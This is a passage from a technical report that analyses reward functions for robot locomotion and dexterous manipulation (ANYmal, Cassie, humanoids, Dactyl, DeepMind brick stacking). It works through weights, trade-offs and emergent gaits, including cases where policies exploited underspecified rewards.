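| Collisions | −0.001 | −1 | Hardware, look |
| Fall | none, but it ends the episode | −0.5 | Task, hardware |
| Joint below its lower limit | none | −10 | Hardware |
| Joint above its upper limit | none | −10 | Hardware |
| Torque above the motor's limit | none | −0.0002 | Hardware, simulator |
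| Time each foot spends in the air | 2 | 1 | Look, simulator |
| Hard contact forces | none | −1 | Hardware, simulator |

Some weights in the two lists are not directly comparable because the lists define the same quantity differently. For example, Rudin and colleagues square the torque, while Escontrela and colleagues print it without the square.

Most style terms belong to more than one group, and the reasons researchers give for them do not settle how to classify them. Rudin and colleagues say they penalise torque, acceleration, abrupt commands and collisions for "a smoother, more natural motion", although the first three look like engineering concerns. Escontrela and colleagues describe most of the thirteen style terms as defences against behaviour that an underspecified reward allows. Hwangbo and colleagues had earlier used a smoothness term to compensate for shortcomings in their motor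 model. All three reasons can apply to one weight, because a policy that jerks its legs wears out motors, relies on the simulator's errors and looks bad.

The bonus for keeping feet in the air is the clearest matter of taste. Rudin and colleagues say that it makes the robot take longer steps, "which results in a more visually appealing behavior". It also happens to keep the feet from vibrating, since a foot that stays up for half a second cannot vibrate against the ground.

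The weight on collisions differs by a factor of 1,000 between two versions of the same reward. The collision term counts contacts of the knees and shanks, and of the feet with vertical surfaces such as the front of a stair. Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a control step, so each weight gives a reward per second. With a weight of −0.001, a knee that rests on the ground for a second reduces the reward by 0.001, about as much as a speed error of 1.6 centimetres per second does. With a weight of −1, it reduces the reward by as much as the robot can get for tracking velocity perfectly.

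The reward table does not specify a gait, so the gait depends a good deal on the robot's body. Every policy that Rudin and colleagues trained for ANYmal trotted, but often with a dragging leg or with the body unreasonably high or low, which they fixed by tuning the reward weights. An older ANYmal and one carrying a robotic arm learned with the same reward. The A1, which weighs a quarter as much, needed smaller torque penalties, and the two-legged robot Cassie did not walk properly until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

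### Exchange rates between bobbing and speed

In the reward as Escontrela and colleagues print it, the robot earns exp(−e) for a speed error of e and loses 2 × w² for a vertical speed of w. A vertical speed of 0.3 metres per second therefore lowers the reward by 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, about as much as a speed error of 0.2 metres per second, which lowers it by 1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.18.

Rudin and colleagues' formula gives a different result because its speed term is exp(−e²/0.25) and its vertical penalty is 4 × w². The same bobbing lowers the reward by 0.36, as much as a speed error of 0.33 metres per second. The two formulas differ more for gentle movement. A vertical speed of 0.1 metres per second lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.1 in the 2021 formula, but only as much as an error of 0.02 in the later one.

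In the 2021 version, whether by design or not, the reward penalizes small forward and vertical speed errors equally. For a small forward error e, exp(−e²/0.25) is close to 1 − 4e², so the robot loses about 4e². It loses 4w² for a vertical speed of w, so the reward penalizes bobbing as it would a failure to follow a command of zero vertical speed. As errors grow, the forward penalty levels off but the vertical penalty keeps increasing.

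The vertical penalty also applies on stairs, because Rudin and colleagues use one reward for all terrains. Their hardest stairs have steps 0.2 metres high and 0.3 metres deep. A robot that climbs them at 0.75 metres per second, the forward speed commanded in their tests, rises at 0.5 metres per second. The penalty is then 4 × 0.5² = 1, which cancels the whole reward for matching the command. Standing at the bottom earns 0.11. If only these two terms counted and the body rose steadily, the best choice would be to climb at a forward speed a little under 0.5 metres per second, which earns 0.34. The robots did learn to climb, with a success rate of nearly 100%, but the penalty against bobbing also discourages going upstairs.

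### Feet and motor commands, term by term

The air-time bonus depends on how long each foot stays off the ground. When a foot lands after t seconds in the air, the robot receives 2 × (t − 0.5), multiplied by the length of a control step. The bonus is negative if the foot was in the air for less than half a second.

A robot that takes short steps also lands more often. Suppose each of the four feet spends as long on the ground as in the air. With 50 control steps a second, the term then comes to

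0.08 × (1 − 0.5/t)

per second. Steps of 0.3 seconds cost about 0.05 a second and steps of 0.1 seconds cost 0.32, while perfect velocity tracking earns 1. Long steps never earn more than 0.08. In effect the bonus for long steps is a penalty on pattering, although half a second is still somebody's idea of a good stride. At 1 metre per second it implies a full metre of travel per stride, for a robot with legs 55 centimetres long.

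Hwangbo and colleagues had based their foot-clearance term on height. For each foot in the air, the term squares the difference between the foot's height and 7 centimetres, then multiplies the result by the foot's horizontal speed. Multiplying by speed lets a foot be low when it is about to land, because it is barely moving forward by then.

With the published weight of 0.1, the penalty for not lifting the feet is very small. A foot that skims the ground at 1 metre per second reduces the reward by 0.0005 per second, as much as a speed error of 7 millimetres per second. This can break ties between strides that are otherwise equally good, but does little else. The penalty for slipping is far larger. A foot that slides along the ground at 0.1 metres per second reduces the reward as much as a speed error of about 0.15 metres per second.

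The action-rate term penalizes changes in the policy's commands, which are target angles for the joints. Fifty times a second, the reward function subtracts each joint's previous target from its new one, squares the difference and adds up the squares over the joints. Squaring makes the penalty smaller for gradual movement. Moving a target by 0.5 radians in one jump gives 0.25, while ten steps of 0.05 give 0.025 altogether. The squares for a target that flips back and forth by 0.2 radians at every step add up to 2 in a second, a hundred times as much as for a target that sweeps steadily through one radian in that time.

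The missing squares in the later list would matter here. Without the square, a single joint receives the same total penalty for a jump as for a gradual sweep over the same distance. Such a penalty discourages movement in general and no longer does much to encourage smoothness.

### Gaits as foot timing

Rudin and colleagues were somewhat proud that their reward didn't specify a gait. Siekmann and colleagues instead wanted a reward for the robot Cassie that let a designer choose a gait, such as walking or hopping, and get it. Designers usually specified a gait by giving the agent a reference movement to copy, but good references are hard to find and restrict the robot to one trajectory.

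In walking, a foot moves without bearing force during the swing phase and bears force without moving during the stance phase. The reward uses a clock that repeats with each stride to penalize force on the foot during swing and movement of the foot during stance. It leaves movement during swing and force during stance unpenalized. The policy also receives the clock as input, since it could not otherwise determine which penalty applies.

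Two settings then produce most of the gaits. The first is the offset between the feet, which is zero for hopping, where both feet swing together, half a cycle for walking and running, and in between for galloping. The second is the share of the cycle that each foot spends in swing. With an offset of half a cycle and a share of 40%, both feet are on the ground for a fifth of the time, which is walking. With a share of 60%, both feet are in the air for a fifth of the time, which is running. Skipping needs four phases per foot instead of two. To stop the reward from jumping at the boundaries between phases, Siekmann and colleagues treated the start and end of each phase as slightly uncertain and used the average penalty, which made learning more stable.

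The penalty for foot force is 1 − exp(−F²/100), with F in newtons. It reaches 0.63 at 10 newtons and 0.98 at 20, so a light scuff during swing is penalized almost as much as a full step. In the reward for a policy that can perform several gaits, foot timing has a weight of 0.4 and each command (forward speed, sideways speed and heading) a weight of 0.3. One foot that touches down at the wrong moment therefore lowers the reward at that moment more than any error in forward speed does, so a designer who uses this reward has ranked foot timing above matching the commanded speed.

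The method worked on the real robot, which walked, ran, hopped, galloped and skipped. Policies for a single gait were straightforward to train, but training one policy for several gaits again required patches to the reward, because some policies walked lopsidedly when told to hop. Siekmann and colleagues added a penalty for feet that are far apart, active only during hopping, and another for moving when the command is to stand. People supplied the gaits as a biomechanical description of how bipeds move their feet, without having to record anyone walking. Training with the robot's simulated body determined what the clock left unspecified, such as how far to bend the knee or how to recover from a kerb.

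### Humanoids and posture as a potential

Ha and colleagues' 2024 survey describes how methods for four-legged robots spread rapidly to two-legged and humanoid ones. Many of the reward terms carried over. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained the MIT Humanoid to run with a framework that Rudin and colleagues had released. Their weights for speed and turning are 10 and 5, the same two-to-one ratio as in the 2021 table. They also kept penalties for torque, abrupt commands, excessive joint angles and falls, and added one for changes in the rate at which commands change.

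Three more posture terms reward an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and joint positions in which the hips do not twist and the left and right legs have the same angles. This is an odd kind of symmetry for a runner, whose legs mirror each other half a stride apart, not at the same instant. Siekmann and colleagues had sought symmetry by adding a mirror condition to the learning algorithm without changing the reward.

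Without the posture terms, the simulated robot ran with its legs turned inward. According to Jeon and colleagues, this is likely because the stance gives more sideways stability early in training, when most attempts end in a fall. The robot then kept this stance and often fell in fast turns.

The posture terms are therefore a good test for potential-based shaping, which in theory guides learning without changing the best policy. Jeon and colleagues compared three versions, with ten training runs each: no posture terms, posture terms that add reward directly at every step, and the same terms as potentials, which reward only improvement. Both kinds of posture term corrected the inward legs. The potentials learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher on the original terms, and their variance between runs was about half that of the other two versions.

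The larger difference appeared when they multiplied the posture weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. With direct rewards, a weight that was too high led the robot to perfect its posture and neglect running. Rewarding an upright torso did particular harm, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. With potentials, the results were similar over most of the range. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the designers' figure of 0.6. With potentials it ran at 0.639 metres, so the designers' figure had helped it learn without determining how it ran.

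One detail qualifies the comparison. The theorem requires the discount factor in the shaping formula, but training was unstable with it, so Jeon and colleagues left it out and accepted that the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The size of the departure is easy to work out. Their shaping reward is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is the harmless potential. The rest is an ordinary direct reward for good posture, with its weight multiplied by 1 − γ, or 0.01 for their γ of 0.99. The upright-torso reward therefore had an effective weight of 0.01, compared with 5 in the direct version. The designers' preference for good posture was still in the reward, but five hundred times weaker. Even at ten times the weight it would have been mild, which probably explains part of the robustness.

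The trained humanoids also landed on the heel and pushed off from the toe, as people do, although no term in any version rewarded this. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the soft control of the joints led to this gait, but they did not isolate the cause.

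## Low energy use as a source of natural gaits, 2018 to 2026

Animals have to find the food that fuels their movement, so evolution should favour those that use less energy to move. If gaits look natural because they use little energy, a designer can reward an agent for reaching a given speed, penalise energy use and leave the rest of the gait to physics. This reward would be much shorter than the one Rudin and colleagues wrote for ANYmal, which has separate terms for bobbing, jerky commands and short steps. Those style terms would all be stand-ins for energy use, and the reward would not need to include anyone's taste in gaits.

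Biologists had evidence for part of this argument long before anyone trained a robot this way. In *Gait and the Energetics of Locomotion in Horses* (1981), Hoyt and Taylor compared the energy horses use in different gaits across a range of speeds and explained changes of gait as a way to save energy. In *Computer Optimization of a Minimal Biped Model Discovers Walking and Running* (2006), Srinivasan and Ruina modeled a two-legged animal as a point mass on massless legs. Their search for the movements that use the least energy produced both walking and running. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar and colleagues note that most biomechanical studies take the gaits as given and cover only straight-line movement on flat ground. A robot with heavy legs and real motors, whose controller learns from scratch, is a harder test of whether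 saving energy produces natural gaits.

### Cheap and symmetric

In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) tried to produce natural gaits in simulated bodies by reducing energy use, without any recorded movement. They observed that most reward functions already penalized energy use, but too lightly to prevent excessive torque. Designers kept the penalty light because a heavy one can stop an agent from learning to balance.

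Yu and colleagues kept the penalty high and added a virtual assistant, which acts like an invisible spring at the pelvis, to keep the body from falling sideways and push it up to speed. They weakened the assistant during training until the body moved on its own. Without this help, the agents typically learned to stand still or fall slowly.

Yu and colleagues used a reward with terms for speed, an upright torso, sideways drift, the size of the motor torques and survival, but none for footfalls or arm movement. A two-legged body walked at 1 metre per second and ran at 5, with both feet leaving the ground. A four-legged body trotted at 2 metres per second, and at 7 it either trotted or galloped, depending on the random starting point. The humanoid relaxed its arms when walking and swung them when running. When the team cut the torque weight for the two-legged walker from 0.4 to 0.1 and trained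 it with a standard algorithm, it still walked, but jerkily and with about three times the torque.

Low energy use did not make the gaits symmetric, though. Without a separate symmetry term, the running biped used its legs very unevenly, yet it needed only 9% more torque than the symmetric runner. At the published weights, that extra torque lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.05 metres per second. Yu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies when the policy's commands for a pose and for its mirror image do not mirror each other. They put it in the learning algorithm instead of the reward because it depends on the policy, not on what the body does. Because the penalty compares commands and not poses, a humanoid with a 10-kilogram object in one hand could still walk unevenly to compensate.

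Yu and colleagues adjusted the reward weights by hand for each body and speed. The humanoid's torque weight was 0.3 for walking and 0.15 for running, while the four-legged body's rose from 0.2 to 0.35 at the higher speed. They set torque limits according to how strong each joint seemed to them, and when they greatly increased the humanoid's leg strength, it hopped. They acknowledged that the movement was still less convincing than animation based on recorded data.

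### One energy term on a real robot

Fu and colleagues made the case for energy on hardware, with the four-legged Unitree A1. Their reward at each step is

−20 × |v − v\*| − s² − ω² − 0.04 × P + 20 × v\*

Here v is forward speed, v\* the target speed, s sideways speed and ω the turning rate. P is the mechanical power of the 12 motors. The last term is a survival bonus.

The bonus exactly cancels the speed penalty for standing still, which is also 20 × v\*. A motionless robot therefore earns nothing, and a robot that moves straight ahead at or below the target speed earns

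20 × v − 0.04 × P = 20 × (v − 0.002 × P)

The toy walker at the start of this report uses this rule, with c = 0.002. The target only sets a ceiling, and speed above it lowers the reward. Without the bonus, every step would lose reward, which would favour falling early.

The implied trade-off is 500 watts per metre per second, so a speed error of 0.1 metres per second lowers the reward as much as using 50 watts. In simulation the robot's trot used only about 40 watts, so even cutting that to zero would not make up for the speed error. The energy term therefore gives the robot little incentive to slow down, but it can favour one gait over another at the same speed.

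Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same constants for all three. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, putting down one foot after another. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal pairs of feet landing together. At 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet in the air for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the real robot without further training, although it bounced at 1.7 metres per second instead of 1.5.

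They compared the energy use in simulation with that of a model-based controller, which calculates foot forces for a footfall sequence that a person has fixed in advance. They also compared Froude numbers, v²/(g × h), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at equal Froude numbers.

| | Walk | Trot | Bounce |
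|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed (m/s) | 0.375 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Energy per metre, learned policy (J) | 30.7 | 41.2 | 90.7 |
| Energy per metre, model-based controller (J) | 87.0 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Froude number, robot | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
| Froude number, sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Froude number, horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Froude number, dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The learned policy used 65% less energy than the model-based controller when walking and 47% less when trotting, but only 3% less when bouncing. The model-based controller does not optimise the path of the swinging leg for energy, which leaves room for savings. Fu and colleagues ran the model-based controller with all three gaits over a range of speeds and found that each gait was efficient in only part of the range, much as Hoyt and Taylor found in horses.

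The robot's Froude numbers depend only on its hip height and speed, and the team chose the speeds, so the close match with sheep reflects that choice. A trot at 1.15 metres per second would have given 0.50, the figure for dogs. The animal figures also describe the speeds at which animals change gait, while the robot's describe the speeds at which the team tested it. If a bounce counts as a gallop, the comparison does show that the robot used the expected type of gait at a sheep-like speed.

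Torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and command size also fell during training, although this reward, unlike others, does not penalize them. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reductions usually produced by penalties are by-products of saving energy. But an untrained robot flails, so almost any working gait would lower these quantities.

### What the energy term needed

Removing the energy term gives stronger evidence, because all the resulting policies tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency, like the vibrating policy that Escontrela and colleagues produced by rewarding only speed. Fu and colleagues warn that such movement could burn out real motors. So on this robot, the energy term had much of the effect of a long list of style penalties.

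The energy term was not enough by itself. When Fu and colleagues kept it but trained on perfectly flat ground, all 10 runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. This is a problem for the claim that low energy use produces natural gaits, because animals show their most regular gaits on flat ground. One likely reason is that barely clearing the ground uses less energy than swinging a foot high, so the energy term favors low steps. The walk, trot and bounce emerged on ground with random bumps, which a low foot can catch on. Hwangbo and colleagues had used a reward term for foot clearance, and Fu and colleagues write that the uneven ground replaced such terms.

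A single policy for all speeds also failed at first. Trained on randomly chosen target speeds, it learned to walk and trot but still trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. The reward favoured gaits that used less energy at those speeds, so the problem was probably in the learning, as Fu and colleagues also believe. They then trained a new policy to copy the commands of the three single-speed policies at their respective speeds, and gradually reduced the pressure to copy until only the reward remained. The new policy changed gait smoothly as the target speed changed. No one demonstrated a gait, but people chose the speeds at which the three original policies learned.

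Some design choices lie outside the reward formula. An episode ended if the body dropped below 0.28 metres, rolled by more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees) or pitched by more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees). These limits matter because a penalty on power does not discourage a deep crouch. Fu and colleagues also kept the commanded joint angles close to the standing pose, within 0.15 radians for sideways hip movement and 0.4 radians for the other joints. Together, these constraints ruled out many strange gaits from the start. For rough ground, they suggest adding penalties, such as one on hard impacts, to protect the hardware. The reward is short partly because the terrain, posture limits and command range encode preferences that other designers write as reward terms.

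Reward functions that penalize energy use define it in different ways. If one motor puts 10 watts into a movement while another absorbs 6 watts by braking, Fu and colleagues' formula, as printed, adds the two with their signs and penalizes 4 watts, as if the braking motor returned all the energy it absorbed. A penalty on positive work alone counts 10 watts, and one on absolute power counts 16. Yu and colleagues penalized torque instead. All of these definitions treat flailing as wasteful, but they can rank two competent gaits differently.

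### Muscles, effort and pain

If animals look natural because they save energy, a simulated human body should be a good place to see it. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, trained four models of the human body that move by activating muscles, with 18, 22, 80 and 90 muscles. The reward is

speed − effort − pain

The speed term reaches its maximum of 1 at 1.2 metres per second, close to the most economical human walking speed. Effort combines the cube of each muscle's activity, abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of muscles working above 15% of their maximum. "Pain" stands for loads that could cause injury, namely torque that pushes a joint past its limit and ground forces above 1.2 times body weight.

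An effort weight high enough to produce energy-efficient walking late in training made learning collapse when applied from the start. The speed term already gives the agent exp(−1.2²), or 0.24, for standing still, and Schumacher and colleagues suspect that a heavy effort penalty leads the agent to do almost nothing before it discovers how to get more reward. They therefore raised the weight only while the agent kept up its speed, and lowered it when performance dropped.

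The reward includes pain terms because the model's lowest-effort way to stand on a leg was unnatural. It pushed the knee far past straight and let the joint limit carry the load. This would injure a person, but the simulated joint has no ligaments to tear, so the model avoids the strain only if the reward penalizes it. In an experiment that removed the reward terms in turn, the versions without pain terms produced the worst gaits. The strong claim that low energy use alone produces natural gaits therefore fails here.

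Schumacher and colleagues set the remaining four weights by searching for the values that made the model's walking most like a human's. They measured the likeness as the share of the gait cycle in which the model's average joint angles stayed within the normal spread of recorded human data. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists the values the search found: 0.097 for smoothness, 1.579 for the number of active muscles, 0.131 for joint strain and 0.073 for hard landings.

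The training itself used no recorded movement, but the recordings determined the weights. For the published comparison, Schumacher and colleagues also selected the most human-like policy that appeared at any point in ten training runs.

Four weights are too few to store a gait, however. The same weights worked for all four bodies and in two simulators, which suggests that they capture something general about walking and are not a disguised recording. The match with human data was 67% and 73% for the models with 18 and 22 muscles, but only 50% for the model with 90 muscles and 43% for the one with 80. A natural gait can score low on this measure if its joint angles are slightly shifted. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the gap between the 90-muscle and 80-muscle models is partly due to how the bodies are modelled. The simulator for the 90-muscle model includes elastic tendons, which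 the other simulator omits.

Schumacher and colleagues also tried other versions of the energy penalty, including an estimate of metabolic energy and the cost of transport. Some of these produced low muscle activity but movement further from human data. They conjecture that minimising energy is "not enough of an incentive" when the learning method is as flexible as reinforcement learning. Older methods for simulating human walking did produce natural gaits by saving energy, but many of them specified more of the gait in advance, for example through a fixed set of reflexes.

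For running, Schumacher and colleagues removed the effort penalty from the reward, because people do not try to save energy in a short sprint, and added a penalty for body parts hitting each other. Without the collision penalty, the models often crossed their legs and hopped.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the 90-muscle model again but replaced several of the weighted penalties with limits. Their reward contains only effort, but designers still have to set the limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. When the body breaks a limit, the agent loses part of its current reward and part of the value of everything that follows. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, if a small violation persists and the agent keeps 90% of the value at each step, the total of a steady reward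 falls from 100 times its value per step to about 8 times. A brief violation reduces the total much less. The method matched the best gait that Schumacher and colleagues' approach produced, and reached its best match after 21 million simulated steps instead of 90 million.

### Humanoids in 2026

The difficulty that Yu and colleagues described in 2018 has persisted. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, write that energy penalties still tend to have little effect on excessive torque. They too make energy a limit, so that training maximizes the reward for walking subject to an upper bound on energy use. The algorithm raises the weight on energy use while the robot exceeds the bound and lowers it once the robot is within it. The designer sets the bound in physical units and tightens it step by step, instead of choosing how to weigh speed against energy.

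On BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot, the method used about a sixth of the energy of a model-based controller and less than half that of standard reinforcement learning. The robot walked with straighter knees, lighter steps and less shaking. Huang and colleagues did not design these features by hand, but they did specify other parts of the gait. A second limit kept the movement close to a reference motion, a schedule set when each foot should swing or stand, and the arms did not move. The energy limit therefore did not have to produce walking on its own.

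In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the physics during training instead of the final reward. They drew on simple machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, using gravity to replace the energy lost at each step. Early in training, they tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees in the simulator while the ground stayed flat. On a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, a 5-degree tilt amounts to a push of about 28 newtons in the direction of travel, which supplies roughly a fifth of the mechanical work that the ordinary policy does at 1 metre per second.

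They also added temporary reward terms, including a penalty on positive motor work. Unlike an absolute-power penalty, it does not penalize the motors for absorbing energy, which the robot must do to keep its torso stable. They then gradually removed the tilt and the extra terms, and the last part of training used the same reward as the ordinary policy.

In simulation, the guided policies had a cost of transport 6.8% lower than the ordinary ones at 0.5 metres per second and 15.2% lower at 2 metres per second, averaged over five training runs. At 1 metre per second, the temporary terms alone lowered it by 5.9%, and the terms and the tilt together lowered it by 9.7%. Both groups finished training on the same reward, so its weights cannot explain the difference; the gait depended on where the search had started. Two designers could therefore give energy use the same weight and still get robots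 that use different amounts of energy.

Choi and colleagues reduced energy use further by adding a style reward based on recordings of people walking. The combination cut the cost of transport by 18.7% in simulation, across all directions of movement. On the real robot, the cost of transport for forward walking fell by 16.3% with the recordings and by 4.5% without them, a reduction within the variation between trials.

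Escontrela and colleagues had also obtained a low cost of transport by copying a dog, but imitation does not guarantee low energy use. Choi and colleagues explain that people store energy in elastic tendons, which the robot's motors do not have, so the same movement can take a different amount of work. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) similarly point out, in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, that a robot that copies an animal's gait does not automatically acquire the way the animal's body absorbs impacts. They added a reward for absorbing impacts passively, which lowered the cost of transport by up to 32%.

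## Rewards for robot hands, from Dactyl in 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's best-known reward for a robot hand had no style terms, although a hand can turn an object in many ways that end with the same result and so might seem to need as many as a walking robot. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, Dactyl, which controls the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a human-shaped robot hand with 24 joints and 20 motors. A block rests on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to a target orientation. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target, a new target appears, and this continues until the block falls. The policy trained entirely in simulation and then ran on the real hand.

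The reward for each step of 80 milliseconds is

(d − d′) + 5 for reaching a target − 20 for dropping the block

Here d is the angle in radians between the block and its target before the step, and d′ is the angle after it.

### What a drop costs

Rotating the block half a turn (π radians) earns 3.14, and the bonus for reaching the target raises the total to about 8.1. The policy usually earns slightly less, about 7.7, because the target counts as reached once the block is within 0.4 radians. The penalty for dropping the block is 20, which cancels the reward from about two and a half such goals.

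These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a half-trained policy can either try for a target half a turn away or hold the block still. If nothing after this goal counted, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of a drop was below 28%. But an episode also ends when the policy goes eight seconds without reaching its target, so holding still forfeits all later goals, just as a drop does. Suppose a skilled policy reaches a target like this every four seconds. With OpenAI's discount factor of 0.998, the next goal and all those after it are worth about 81 together, so trying is worthwhile unless the chance of a drop is above 80%. The penalty therefore deters half-trained policies much more than skilled ones, in large part because of the time limit, which is not part of the reward formula.

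The angle term barely favors any one way of getting the block to its target, since turning it away and back again earns nothing overall. It is very nearly potential-based shaping, with −d as the potential. Like Jeon and colleagues' posture terms, it leaves the discount factor out of the shaping formula, which here amounts to a penalty of 0.002 per step for each radian still to go. Holding the block half a turn from its target for the full eight seconds adds up to a penalty of about 0.63, so the term mildly favors speed.

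OpenAI's formula differs from a strict potential at two moments. When a new target appears, the angle jumps, and a strict potential would subtract the jump from the agent's reward. OpenAI's formula doesn't, so the agent receives 5 plus roughly the size of the turn for each goal. The agent cannot choose its targets, so this mostly just makes goals more rewarding. When the block falls, a strict potential would have to return to zero, which would add the remaining angle, up to 3.14, to the agent's reward. OpenAI's formula omits this bonus. A similar bonus led beginners into the lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes.

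### Human grasps without human data

The trained policies used many of the grasps that people use. Andrychowicz and colleagues show six of them, including a pinch between two fingertips, a three-fingered tripod grasp and a power grasp, in which the whole hand closes around the object. The policies also learned finger gaiting, in which some fingers hold the object while another lets go and moves to a new position, and they used gravity to help turn the block. The team writes that it used no human demonstrations and did "not encode any prior into the reward function".

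This is a fair description of the reward, which has no term for fingers, although the numbers 5 and −20 reflect people's judgments about risk. But people also shaped the result in other ways, starting with the hand. A hand with a thumb opposite four fingers can hold a small block securely in few ways that a person's hand cannot, so some resemblance to human grips was likely whatever the reward.

The starting position helps too. The block begins on the palm, which can carry its weight while the fingers move. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AnyRotate*, note that holding an object while manipulating it is harder when the palm does not face upwards. A policy that had to start with the palm facing down might have learned different grasps or failed to learn any.

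The task nearly requires finger gaiting. A finger can push the block only so far before reaching the end of its range, so to keep turning the block without putting it down, the hand has to let go with some fingers and grip again. OpenAI picked this task partly because people are good at it, and the paper describes the human hand as a source of inspiration for research on manipulation.

Another problem is that the team sorted the grasps with a published taxonomy of human grasp types, which has no category for a grasp that people never use. The six pictures show that these grasps occurred, but not how often, or how many of the policy's other grasps fitted no human type.

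The policy's choice of finger is the best evidence that it was not simply acting like a person. For precision grasps it tended to use the little finger, whereas people prefer the index or middle finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the Shadow hand's little finger has one more joint than the index, middle and ring fingers, which makes it more dexterous. A policy trained to copy people would probably have used the index finger. The policy's resemblance to people therefore seems to come largely from the shape of the hand, since its behaviour differed from theirs where the hand's shape did.

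Locking the wrist joint made the grasps look more human without any change to the reward. The real hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and the wrist joint broke more than any other, so the team trained a version with that joint locked. This version handled the block "much more deliberately" and frequently used the human-like grasps. In simulation the two versions were almost equal, averaging 43.4 consecutive rotations with the wrist free and 44.2 with it locked, out of a maximum of 50. On the real hand they averaged 18.8 and 26.4, but that comparison is rough because each version had only ten trials, run at different times.

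OpenAI used methods outside the reward to do some of what style terms do for walking robots. To avoid damaging the hand, it smoothed commands with a moving average before they reached the motors, instead of penalizing abrupt ones. It also varied the simulated physics between episodes, for example by changing friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%. Learning with this variation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 without it. But the policy trained with all of the variation achieved a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, compared with 0 for a policy trained with none.

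### The same reward for a Rubik's cube

A year later OpenAI used the same hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, kept the reward unchanged, with a term for getting closer to the goal, 5 for reaching it and −20 for dropping the cube.

The reward covered only handling the cube, with nothing for solving it. An existing program, written by people, worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy carried them out one at a time. The team found that turning the top face was far simpler than turning any other, so it allowed two kinds of goal, a quarter turn of the top face and a flip that brings another face to the top. Goals were random during training. When the faces were aligned, the next goal was equally likely to be a quarter turn or a flip. The policy therefore earned 5 for a move whether it scrambled the cube or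 helped solve it.

The team also changed how the simulated physics varied, using a program to widen the ranges of friction, size and other properties whenever the policy did well with the current ones. The best policy trained this way averaged 32.0 rotations on the original block task, compared with 18.8 for the 2018 policy. The 2018 policy averaged only 4.0 when the team reran it on the modified hand, which shows how sensitive such results are to hardware. The reward stayed the same, so it cannot explain the improvement.

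### A brick that never reached the stack

OpenAI's reward function gives 5 points once for reaching a goal, which then disappears. A reward given continuously for being partway through a task is easier to exploit. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind encountered this problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), when they trained a simulated robot arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another.

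The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, because random movement almost never stacks two bricks. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the steps leading up to a finished stack.

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Lifted brick approaching the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
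| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The arm learned the full task with all of these rewards, but with rewards only for reaching, lifting and stacking, it got no further than grasping the brick.

Popov and colleagues describe three failures they met while designing the terms. In one, the agent kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the reward for holding stopped before the reward for stacking began. With the published weights, an arm holding the brick just above the other one earns about 0.5 per step, or 50 in total if 100 steps remain. If putting the brick down takes 10 steps with no reward, a successful stack earns 1 per step for the other 90 steps, or 90 in total. Ignoring discounting, an arm that gets nothing after a failed attempt should try only if it succeeds more than 56% of the time. Early in training the arm succeeds much less often, so it keeps holding the brick and gets no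 practice at stacking.

In another case the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The designers had reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it, but they measured from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping it presumably raised that point. This was a measurement error, whereas the agent that did not stack was responding to reward weights that worked as written.

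In the remaining failure, the agent earned the reward for lifting but grasped the brick in a way that left it in a position unsuitable for stacking. People usually pick up a brick with the next step in mind, but the reward for lifting did not account for this.

DeepMind's team also trained the arm without the extra terms. The team started each attempt somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm sometimes began with the brick in its grip or almost in place. The plain reward of 1 for a finished stack was then enough for the arm to learn the task in about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. The arm still received knowledge of how to stack bricks from the existing controller, through the starting positions instead of the reward.

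### Holding a drill by its handle

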